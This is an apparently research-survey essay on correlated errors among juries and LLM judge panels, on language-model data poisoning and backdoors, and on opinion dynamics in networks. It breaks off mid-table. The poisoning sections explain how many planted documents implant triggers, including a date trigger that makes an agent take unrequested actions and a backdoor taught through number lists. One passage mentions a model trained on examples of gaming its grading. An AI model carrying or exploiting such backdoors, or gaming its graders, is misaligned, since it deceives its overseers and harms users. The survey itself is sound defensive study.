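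Correlation among the other sources, by contrast, makes a minority matter less. In the earlier example of a 1% minority, the shift of 0.1 was ten times the noise from a million independent sources. If those sources had a correlation of 0.01, their shared error would keep the noise from falling below 1, and the shift would be at most a tenth of the noise.

### Juries that err together

Votes can be correlated even if no voter influences another, because they can have common causes such as shared evidence or, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the heat in the room. A secret ballot doesn't remove these causes. One repair to Condorcet's theorem is to assume only that votes are independent *given* the common causes. But the theorem also assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and some common causes, such as a lying witness who seems honest, make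 that false.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives the result for very large juries. The chance of a wrong verdict approaches the probability that the shared circumstances leave each juror less than half likely to be right. Compare two juries:

- In the first, the evidence is sound in 90% of cases, and each juror is then right 80% of the time. In the other 10% it is misleading, and each juror is right 30% of the time.
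- In the second, half the cases are easy and each juror is right 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and each juror is right 60% of the time.

We can use the correlation between errors to calculate how much precision an average loses, but not how often a majority will be wrong. For example, two juries can both have jurors who are right 75% of the time overall, with a correlation of 0.12 between any two jurors' errors. Yet as the juries grow, the first jury's majority vote approaches 90% accuracy and the second's approaches 100%. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses an approximation that replaces a correlated jury with a smaller independent one, here of about eight members. That approximation would put both juries at about 95%.

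Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved that larger juries still do better than smaller ones, as long as misleading circumstances are no more common than equally helpful ones.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models make it easy to measure shared errors, because researchers can ask many models thousands of questions with known answers. The results matter because developers often use a panel of models to grade another model's work.

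*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public collections of multiple-choice results. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection (random choice would give 33%) and 42% in the other (random choice would give 13%). More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

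The agreement was even stronger on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Two studies used the formula above to convert correlations into numbers of independent models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another (first row of the table). In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers (the other three rows).

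| Panel | Mean correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven companies | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models in the third row were each right at least 91% of the time, but they all erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more independent, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

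When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The best stable voting rule recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even though some of the rules used the correct answers to set their weights. Replacing the mean with a better rule is therefore unlikely to be enough, because no weighting can add an independent opinion that is missing from the pool. People did better on the same questions, with ten human answers worth four to six independent ones. However, Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

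Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a claim as true. For one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier that share rose slightly.

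Errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Unanimous mistakes are much rarer on some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer on none of 530 mathematics problems and on 6 of 198 hard science questions. At least one of those six was partly a mismatch in units, since the models gave an energy per mole and the answer key gave the same energy per gram.

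Even with more models, the whole pool can fail together more often than pairwise correlations suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Chen also proved that such correlations can't determine how often all the models fail at once, the same difficulty as with the two juries. Models that fail together don't always give the same wrong answer, so these 17 problems are not necessarily cases of false consensus.

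Language models' errors therefore agree far more than they would if they were independent, but the amount of agreement varies greatly with the task. None of these studies shows what happens one stage earlier, when a model learns from documents that contradict one another.

### Training on contradictory answers

Krestnikov tested this by training transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, from scratch on mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. The main training set contained 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random slips, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In another, they followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

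The usual test of what a model has learned compares the probability it gives to the correct solution with the probability it gives to one wrong solution. This is misleading when errors vary. A model with no preference might give half its probability to the correct solution and half to the wrong ones. If there are ten possible wrong solutions, each gets 5%, so the correct one wins the comparison by ten to one. Krestnikov instead counted every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced:

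share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions).

Each problem has one correct and one wrong solution in the training data, so a model that reproduced these frequencies would have a share of 50%, however many forms the errors can take.

The correct solution had a 59.0% share against random errors in a model with 86 million parameters, and a 59.4% share on a separately built set of problems. It won 87% of comparisons in the usual test on the main set, which makes a modest preference look like a very strong one. Its share on the main set was below 50% in three smaller models, at least partly because small models waste probability on solutions that were not in their training data. Even when a similar training set contained no wrong solutions, the correct solution's share in the smallest model was only 64%.

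Against one consistent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any size. Its share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, and between 46.7% and 49.3% when all the solutions compared were equally long. (The false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and a model tends to give shorter texts more probability.)

Larger models gave similar results on problems they had not seen in training. These experiments also included errors that varied from problem to problem but followed a hidden pattern. The last digit of one number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, so a model could learn to predict the error.

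| Wrong solutions in the training data | Share of the correct solution, 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 54.5–56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| Varied errors that one digit predicts | 43.1–44.7% |

In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that fit the false pattern, so the last row doesn't show that the models preferred that pattern. The share fell below 50% because the model also gave probability to other wrong answers, perhaps because its arithmetic was less certain. How predictable the errors are still seems to matter. When the pattern depended on two or three digits, which made it harder to learn, the share was 48% to 49%. When it depended on every number in the problem, the models never learned it and the share was 53% to 56%, similar to the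 share with random errors.

The difference also appeared when the models had to write solutions. The model with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors, but only 35.5% after training with a consistent false rule. This may be partly because random errors split the probability among different wrong answers, as they split votes, so the correct answer can be the most likely one even if its own probability hasn't risen.

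In ordinary prose, too, models learned a consistent falsehood about as well as the truth. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs so that, for example, every "France" became "Japan", and trained models on a mixture of true and altered text. The models favoured the true version in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

### When the correct answers are the minority

A further experiment paired each problem's one correct solution with several wrong ones, each with a different random error. With two wrong solutions, the correct one got 44.9% of the probability, compared with 33.3% under an equal split. With four, it was a fifth of the solutions but got 36.1% of the probability, or 31.4% when all the solutions were equally long. These figures come from two training runs per condition, all using models with 86 million parameters.

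When correct and false solutions each followed a consistent rule, the models favoured whichever kind was more frequent. If 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model favoured it in 72% of comparisons, and if 80% did, it favoured it in 90%. The usual test is fair here because the false rule gives only one wrong solution per problem. These results don't show that training exaggerates a majority, because they measure how often the model found the false solution more probable, not how probable it found it. A model that exactly reproduced the 80% frequency would give the false solution a probability of 80% every time and so favour it in every comparison.

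Together, these results suggest that a consistent minority can have more influence than its share of the pool when the other sources disagree with one another, but not when they agree. If 20 of 100 authors give one answer and the other 80 contradict one another, the 20 may have much more than a fifth of the influence. If the other 80 also agree among themselves, their answer will probably prevail, whether or not it is true.

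The evidence for this is still thin. It comes from a single author, Krestnikov, who studied small models and mostly formal mathematics and has withdrawn three claims from the study's first version. One was that models favour the truth more strongly as the false system becomes more complicated. That claim relied on the usual test, whose score rose from 47% to 79% when a second false rule was added, while the share stayed at 48%. The other two were that correct solutions do worse than chance against a consistent rule and that the preference for correct solutions over random errors appears at every model size.

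A false rule doesn't always do as well as the correct one, even when it is consistent. One such rule changed the result of the first multiplication by a fixed amount and left the rest of the working correct. Against this rule, the correct solution had a share of 55.6% in the model with 86 million parameters and 62.6% in the smallest model. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception.

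The most important limit on the minority result is that the solutions that exceeded their share were both consistent and true, so either property could explain their success. Truth might help because correct mathematics fits together from one problem to the next. When Krestnikov added steps that checked answers across different kinds of problem, models favoured the correct solution over a consistent false rule in 60% to 71% of comparisons, up from about half. That experiment used only the usual test, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit is.

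Repeating the minority experiment with a false rule in place of the correct solutions could separate the two explanations. Each problem would have one solution that follows the false rule, four with different random errors, and no correct solution. If the false rule also got a share of 31% to 36%, consistency would be enough to explain the original result. If it got about 20%, the advantage would seem to depend on truth. The false solutions would have to match the correct ones in length and be about as easy to learn. The experiment would also need several false rules, because the exception shows that one consistent rule can fare quite differently from another.

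## Does the number of examples matter, or their share?

Krestnikov's models learned from conflicting answers to the same problems, so the proportion of each answer was bound to matter. The proportion might not matter for a trigger phrase that almost no other document contains. If 250 documents can teach a model how to react to the phrase, a corpus ten times larger might require 2,500, or 250 might still be enough.

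Researchers call the deliberate planting of such documents *data poisoning* and the planted examples *poisoned*. *Clean data* means the training examples without the planted pattern.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or twice as much. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 randomly scattered poisoned documents that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text.

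The researchers then compared the *perplexity* of each model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing among, and a rise of 50 means the text is visibly degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, so a share 22 times smaller worked about as well.

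In that comparison the models grew along with their data, and larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could have hidden an effect of dilution. Curves published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, may reflect this. The backdoor appeared after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the two largest models but about 150 to 250 in the smallest. The extra runs with 600 million and 2 billion parameters are a cleaner test, because they vary the clean data fourfold without changing the model. In those runs too, the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents.

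Souly and colleagues varied the clean data much more in *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German when it saw a trigger. Making the trigger work more than 80% of the time took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A hundredfold increase in clean data also made little difference in experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which used a different behaviour.

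In a formula fitted to the Llama results, the required number of poisoned examples grows as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. Going from a thousand examples to a billion would add only about seven poisoned examples. However, a curve fitted to such a limited range can't support that extrapolation, and Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different formula.

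The number of poisoned examples required depends heavily on how the model is trained. When the researchers reduced the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) by a factor of 16, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 poisoned examples instead of 20. They also trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on batches of 1,024 examples that were all poisoned. It learned the backdoor after four batches, whether it was about a quarter, half or nearly all of the way through its pretraining. Four batches contain more than 4,000 poisoned examples but cause only four adjustments. The minimum may therefore depend more on the number of adjustments that include poisoned data than on the number of poisoned documents.

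Producing meaningless text and switching languages are also simple behaviours to learn. Both Anthropic and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) caution that the result doesn't show that the same pattern holds for complex behaviours in much larger models.

### A threshold for a more complex behaviour

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested a harder behaviour on a 4-billion-parameter model working as a software agent. The backdoor made the model take an extra, unrequested action once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. Over 161 fine-tuning runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a run as successful if the trigger worked at least 90% of the time.

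No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples and above. When the researchers grouped the runs by the poisoned share of the data, they found no steady trend. Chance played a large part near the threshold. Four runs with the same data and almost the same training loss ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

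These results are good evidence that poisoning fails when there are few poisoned examples, even if they make up a large share of the data. They are weaker evidence that many poisoned examples are enough when their share is tiny, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Every successful run had at least 750 poisoned examples and at most 3,181 clean ones, so at least 19% of its data was poisoned.

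The ratio did affect whether the behaviour stayed hidden, because the clean examples trained the model when not to act. Where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successful models misfired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Where they did outnumber them, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

### Why a smaller share may be enough

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer a mathematical reason why cutting the share of poisoned examples might weaken a backdoor so little. They study a two-class classifier. An attacker takes a share π of the examples in one class, moves each a distance α in a fixed direction (the trigger), and gives them the other class's label. The distance α is the strength of the trigger, or how conspicuous it is.

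Consider first a learner with fixed features, which can only reweight quantities that it already computes. The poisoned examples tilt its weights towards the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to πα. A new input with the trigger lies a distance α along that direction, so the trigger changes the classifier's score by roughly

πα × α = πα².

For the attack to work equally well at a smaller share, α has to grow as π^(−1/2).

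A learner that forms new features needs less. Seddik and Seddik represent it by a single unit that can square part of its input:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

Training adjusts w, β and c, and u is the direction to which the squared part responds. On clean data, β is zero and the squared part does nothing. Poisoned examples switch it on, with β proportional to πα². If u has come to point along the trigger, an input with the trigger also makes the square proportional to α². The score then changes by roughly

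πα² × α² = πα⁴,

and α has to grow only as π^(−1/4). If the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the first learner needs a trigger 100 times as strong, and the second needs one only 10 times as strong. Simulations based on three standard image collections came close to both exponents, though only for shares of 1% and above.

The theory weakens the dependence on share, but it doesn't imply that a constant count is enough. With k poisoned examples in a dataset of size n, the share π is k/n, so if k is fixed, the trigger's strength α still has to grow as n^(1/4). Souly and colleagues used the same trigger phrase at every size. If α is fixed, πα⁴ stays the same only if π does, so the formula taken literally requires a constant share. Larger networks might represent a rare phrase more sharply, which would amount to a stronger trigger, but Seddik and Seddik don't show this. They also assume unlimited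 data, so the number of examples doesn't appear in their equations, and they leave finite training sets to future work.

### Clean data that strengthens the signal

So far, clean data has either diluted a planted signal or left it unchanged. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also strengthen it.

The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from output that seems unrelated to it, if the model started as a copy of the one that wrote the output. Here the training had no visible effect. The fine-tuned copy never answered in German when "Michael" asked it ordinary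 questions.

The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, written for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. The student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still never answered anyone else in German. Longer training can't explain this, because the same number of training steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone gave 0%. A shortage of poisoned lists doesn't explain that 0% either, because with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate never exceeded 4%.

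Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the data don't show which of them goes with the leaning towards German. Training favours small changes to the model, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change because the task affects the network much more strongly than a name does. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German never appears in the answers. The clean lists contain the same task without the leaning, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

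In their formula, the share of the trait that the student ties to the name is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples and m the number of clean ones. The quantity q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for the same task. The constants a and c express the resistance to change. It is as if the student had already seen a examples of the task alone and c examples of the name alone, none of them with the trait. Because the task has the stronger effect, a is much smaller than c. The table uses 5,000 poisoned examples and the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

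| Clean examples added | L, same task (q = 1) | L, unrelated data (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 3% |

L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/p), no matter how much clean data one adds. This ceiling depends on the number of poisoned examples, and is 77% for 5,000 of them and 25% for 500.

The experiments fit the formula. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, 0% of answers were in German. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned ones produced German in 18% of answers and 400 produced none. Measurements inside the network also fit it. A student trained only on poisoned lists shifted slightly towards German for every name, but not enough to change its answers. A student trained on the mixture shifted about six times as far for Michael and hardly at all for the other names.

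The effect also appeared in an image classifier, where the poisoned examples were the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7. Clarke and colleagues tested whether the patch would make the classifier label other digits as 7. Adding clean examples of 0 to 4 raised the rate at which it did so from 9.8% to 60.5%, while adding the same number of clean examples of other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

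Unrelated data did have some effect in one experiment, where the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the grading of its tasks when given a special instruction. After training on the poisoned examples alone, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to other questions 6.7% of the time when given that instruction. The rate was 15.7% when closely matched clean data was added to the training and 9.7% when unrelated general instructions were added instead.

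The regression doesn't explain every result. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists, although the formula gives an L near zero in that case. All the language experiments fine-tuned small models, so nobody knows whether clean text strengthens planted signals in pretraining.

### Where the share seems to decide

Ordinary web pages seem more likely to dilute a planted preference between well-known companies than a planted strange phrase, because they discuss the companies too. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included some material favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. The planted material made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The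 researchers measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

A larger share produced a larger shift. In the smallest model, the preference for the promoted company rose by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points at the lowest, middle and highest shares. At the highest share, the shift was between 18.6 and 20.7 points in every model, so the share appears to decide the outcome.

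However, each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share put more planted text in a larger model's corpus. Multiplying each share by the corpus size shows that some pairs of models had nearly the same amount of planted text but a tenfold difference in share.

| Parameters | Share of tokens | Planted tokens | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points |
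| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points |

The shifts within each pair are similar, but at a fixed share of 0.001%, the shift was 3.0 points in the smaller of these models and 11.1 in the larger. So the amount of planted text predicts the result better than its share does, except at the highest share, where the effect may have levelled off. This makes the experiment much weaker evidence that share matters than it first appears. It doesn't prove that the amount is what matters, because the larger model may also learn more from each token.

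Instruction tuning, or post-training on example conversations, removed most of the shift, although none of those conversations contained planted material. At the highest share, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. At the lower shares, the largest model kept about a fifth. These remainders are only two or three points, measured on three pairs of companies, so the differences between them mean little.

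Share has a firmer role in the general quality of a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much corrupted training text worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text. If a share e of the data is corrupt, training minimises

(1 − e) × clean loss + e × corrupt loss.

When the share e is small, the best weights move by an amount proportional to e. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so this move raises it only in proportion to e². Halving the share should then cut the damage to a quarter. In the language models that Halder and colleagues trained, the damage did follow a power of the share, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

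They trace such exponents to rare but informative examples, using a simplified model that has to learn many separate quantities. Suppose one example can move its quantity by at most τ.

- If each quantity has only a few clean examples, a single corrupt one can ruin it. The share determines how many quantities suffer, and the average squared error is about e × τ².
- If clean examples are plentiful, every quantity receives some corruption, but the clean data dilute it to about e × τ. The squared error is then about e² × τ².

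With a share of 1% and τ = 1, this gives 0.01 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second. If the learner chooses the best limit τ for each share, the exponents change, but the two cases still follow different laws. Applying this model to real language models requires assumptions that Halder and colleagues describe as open questions.

Something similar happens when an AI system looks up documents instead of training on them. *FORGE* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, found that two or three planted documents had a strong effect when there was no competing evidence. When they appeared among other search results, their effect grew more slowly and depended on their share of the retrieved documents rather than their number.

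### Does contradiction make the difference?

One explanation could reconcile most of these findings. The number of examples would matter when the cue is absent from the clean data, and their share would matter when clean examples contain the cue but pair it with something else.

A model with a single weight b for the cue shows how this could work. Let b be 0 if the model ignores the cue and 1 if it fully follows the planted pattern. If each poisoned example closes a fraction η of the remaining gap, then after k of them

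b = 1 − (1 − η)ᵏ.

With η = 1%, 100 poisoned examples raise b to 0.63 and 250 raise it to 0.92. Clean examples without the cue don't change b, however many there are. But if m clean examples contain the cue and continue normally, each one moves b back towards zero. With thorough training, b then settles near k/(k + m), the poisoned share of the examples with the cue, as it would for an ideal predictor.

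The number lists support this explanation. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of hidden traits in which the poisoned examples had no trigger. Drawing a quarter of the data from a model without the trait stopped nearly all of the transmission. Their own experiment used much the same kind of clean data, but the name Michael set the poisoned lists apart. There, twenty times as many clean lists made the trait stronger.

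Souly and colleagues also found that a few opposing examples could weaken a trigger that a great many neutral ones had not. They used versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had learned to switch to German in response to the trigger, after training on 10,000 examples of which 90 or 180 were poisoned. Further training on 100 German questions with English answers cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%. Those examples opposed the behaviour without containing the trigger, and they came after the poisoned data rather than alongside it, so this is only indirect support.

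Their fine-tuning experiment on Llama increased the clean data a hundredfold, but only by adding harmless, unrelated examples. The poisoned examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger, and the opposing examples were refusals of harmful requests without it. The researchers always kept these two groups equal in size, so the experiment provides less evidence about the effect of contradictory examples than the hundredfold increase might suggest.

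Other results fit less well, because clean training without the cue can still erode a backdoor. In Pythia, the switch to German slowly weakened over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, a long run of harmless examples afterwards brought the trigger's success rate close to zero. Instruction tuning had much the same effect on the company preferences in Graf and colleagues' study.

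A network uses the same weights for many purposes, so unrelated training may disturb b a little. Suppose that each clean example removes a tiny fraction δ of it, and that there are R clean examples for every poisoned one. In a long enough run, b then settles near

η/(η + δR),

which depends on the share again. The count would seem to decide everything as long as R is well below η/δ, and dilution would begin to show beyond that. Souly and colleagues saw no sign of such a limit in pretraining on up to 260 billion tokens, but this doesn't rule one out at several trillion.

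Clarke and colleagues may have reached a limit of this kind with a weak signal. With 500 poisoned lists and 50,000 clean ones, the German rate peaked at 16% in both runs. With 200,000 clean lists, it peaked at 0% in one run and 2% in the other, although the added lists didn't mention Michael. They link the decline to batches that contained less than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the effect persisted even with 400,000 clean ones.

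The company preferences raise a different difficulty, because the shift seemed to follow the amount of planted text even though the web contains plenty of text about Boeing and Airbus. Perhaps little of that text addresses which company is better, so it barely competes with the planted opinion. If so, contradiction has to be defined narrowly, and the number of pages that mention a subject would be a poor guide to how well a planted opinion will survive.

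### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct test would be to vary the number of clean documents that contain the trigger, which none of these studies did. A researcher could keep 250 poisoned documents and add 0, 25, 250 or 2,500 ordinary documents in which the trigger appears and nothing unusual follows. If the explanation is right, the planted continuation should have a probability of about 100%, 91%, 50% and 9% after the trigger, and these probabilities should barely change when the rest of the corpus grows tenfold. If they fall as the corpus grows, unrelated data dilute the signal too.

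A test at the scale of the largest current models would need a corpus of several trillion tokens. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 5.9 trillion tokens, about 250 documents should still be enough if the number of documents is what matters. If their share matters instead, it would take about 5,700 documents to match the 0.00016% that worked in the 13-billion-parameter model.

Such a test could cover many conditions in a single training run. Clarke and colleagues taught one model five backdoors at once, each with its own name and language, so a developer could include many harmless cues and give each a different number of documents. Some cues could trigger a simple change of language and others a sequence of steps, which would show whether complicated behaviours need more examples. Repeating the run with a smaller model on the same data would separate the effect of model size from that of corpus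 size.

The measurements should continue after post-training, since the evidence conflicts on what survives it. Souly and colleagues cite one study in which pretraining backdoors that produced gibberish survived later training, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. In another study they cite, backdoors installed by fine-tuning persisted better in larger models than in smaller ones. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for company preferences, which faded most in their larger models.

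## Do all sources carry the same weight?

Counting documents or taking a plain average of people's opinions gives each source equal weight. In practice, some people reach millions and others reach nobody, and most people have heard other opinions before anyone asks for theirs.

Averaging sources with unequal weights reduces error less than weighting them equally. Suppose an average gives source i the weight wᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and the sources' errors are independent with variance σ². The variance of the average is then σ² × Σwᵢ², the same as for an equally weighted average of 1/Σwᵢ² sources. If one source has half of the total weight, that number is less than four, even if a billion others share the other half.

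### Influence in a network

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of social influence in 1974. Each person starts with an estimate, and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of the current estimates of the people they listen to, which may include their own. If Tᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, then

pᵢ(next round) = Σ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(this round), summed over j.

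The group converges on a single weighted average of the starting estimates if everyone can reach everyone else through some chain of listeners and opinions don't repeat in a fixed cycle. The weights sⱼ satisfy sⱼ = Σ sᵢTᵢⱼ, summed over i, so people are influential if influential people listen to them.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, showed that if the starting errors are independent, such a group converges on the truth as it grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member goes to zero. When all the errors have the same variance σ², the group's variance is σ²Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is the influence of member i. Since the influences add up to 1, Σsᵢ² lies between s₁² and s₁, where s₁ is the largest influence. The group's variance therefore lies between s₁²σ² and s₁σ², so it goes to zero exactly when s₁ does.

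The condition can fail in a network with one hub. Everyone else gives the hub 20% of their weight and keeps 80% for their own opinion. The hub also keeps 80% and spreads the other 20% evenly over everyone else. Suppose the truth is 100, the hub starts at 110, and the others start at an average of 100.

| Round | Hub | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 100 |
| 1 | 108 | 102 |
| 2 | 106.8 | 103.2 |
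| Eventually | 105 | 105 |

The table is the same for ten followers or ten million. If each follower gives the hub a weight a and the hub gives the followers a total weight b, the hub's influence is a/(a + b), which doesn't depend on the number of followers. That is one half here, and would still be one half if both weights were 1%. The hub loses influence as it gives its followers more weight. With a at 1% and b at 20%, its influence is less than 5%.

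Popularity alone is much less dangerous when attention is mutual. If all links run both ways and people weight their contacts equally, a person's influence is their number of contacts divided by the sum of everyone's contact counts. In a network of a million people with 100 contacts each on average, someone with 10,000 contacts has 0.01% of the total influence.

Follower counts can also understate influence. Golub and Jackson describe a chain in which each person gives 90% of their weight to the person before them and 10% to the person after. The first person has nobody before them, so they give that 90% to themselves. Only one other person listens to the first person directly, but in a long chain the first person has about 89% of the influence.

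These results assume that everyone starts with some information. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, a 2016 draft, considers groups in which only a few people do. It constructs networks that would pool information well if everyone had some. But for most choices of the informed few, these networks end up reflecting one person's signal, an outcome the draft calls a "belief dictatorship".

### A member who never listens

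A worse weakness of DeGroot's model is that one person who never changes their mind eventually brings everyone in a finite connected network to that person's opinion, if everyone else keeps averaging. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2021) restates this known result. It happens because the stubborn person's opinion keeps entering the averages and nothing in the model counteracts it.

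One person who never changes their answer can take a very long time to pull a large group toward it. Suppose that n people each take the plain average of the whole group every round, except for one who always says zero. Each round multiplies the others' average by 1 − 1/n, so halving it takes about 0.7n rounds, or about 700,000 in a group of a million.

The result also depends on people having no attachment to their initial opinions. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) describes a successful extension of DeGroot's model, by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, in which people keep giving some weight to their initial opinions. If that weight is 10% in the group of a million, the stubborn member counts for about as much as nine ordinary members, and this influence becomes negligible as the group grows. I find this version more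 believable for most subjects, and researchers have confirmed it in experiments.

Amir and colleagues offer a different remedy, in which people round the opinions they hear to a grid, average them, and round the result to the same grid. In a tie, they choose the value closer to their current opinion.

Suppose everyone in a network has ten friends, no two friends know each other, and everyone holds the opinion 50 except for a stubborn member at 0. On a grid of whole numbers, the stubborn member's friends average nine 50s and a 0, and move to 45. Their other friends average nine 50s and a 45 to get 49.5, which is tied between 49 and 50, so they stay at 50 and the influence stops there. On a grid of tenths, they would move to 49.5, so the influence would reach one step further. A finer grid makes learning more accurate but lets a stubborn person influence more people.

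Rounding also removes small misperceptions. If everyone hears every opinion as slightly higher than it is, exact averaging makes opinions rise forever. Rounding to a grid with spacing 1/m removes any such distortion smaller than 1/(2m).

The guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how many contacts anyone has and the number of people within a given distance of a person doesn't grow too fast as that distance increases. A platform where one account has a hundred million followers breaks the first condition. In other models, the way people forget creates a threshold. In *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026), a single bot shifts the network only if its strength exceeds a sharp threshold that doesn't depend on the network's shape.

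### Following those who went first

People who act in sequence can give enormous weight to whoever happened to act early. Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani and colleagues described this in 1992. Bikhchandani's group called it an *information cascade*.

Suppose people choose between restaurants A and B, one after another, and B is better. Each person has a private hint that is right 60% of the time, and sees the earlier choices but not the hints behind them. People whose evidence is evenly split follow their own hint.

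| Person | Own hint | Evidence they can infer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | One hint for A | A |
| 2 | A | Two for A | A |
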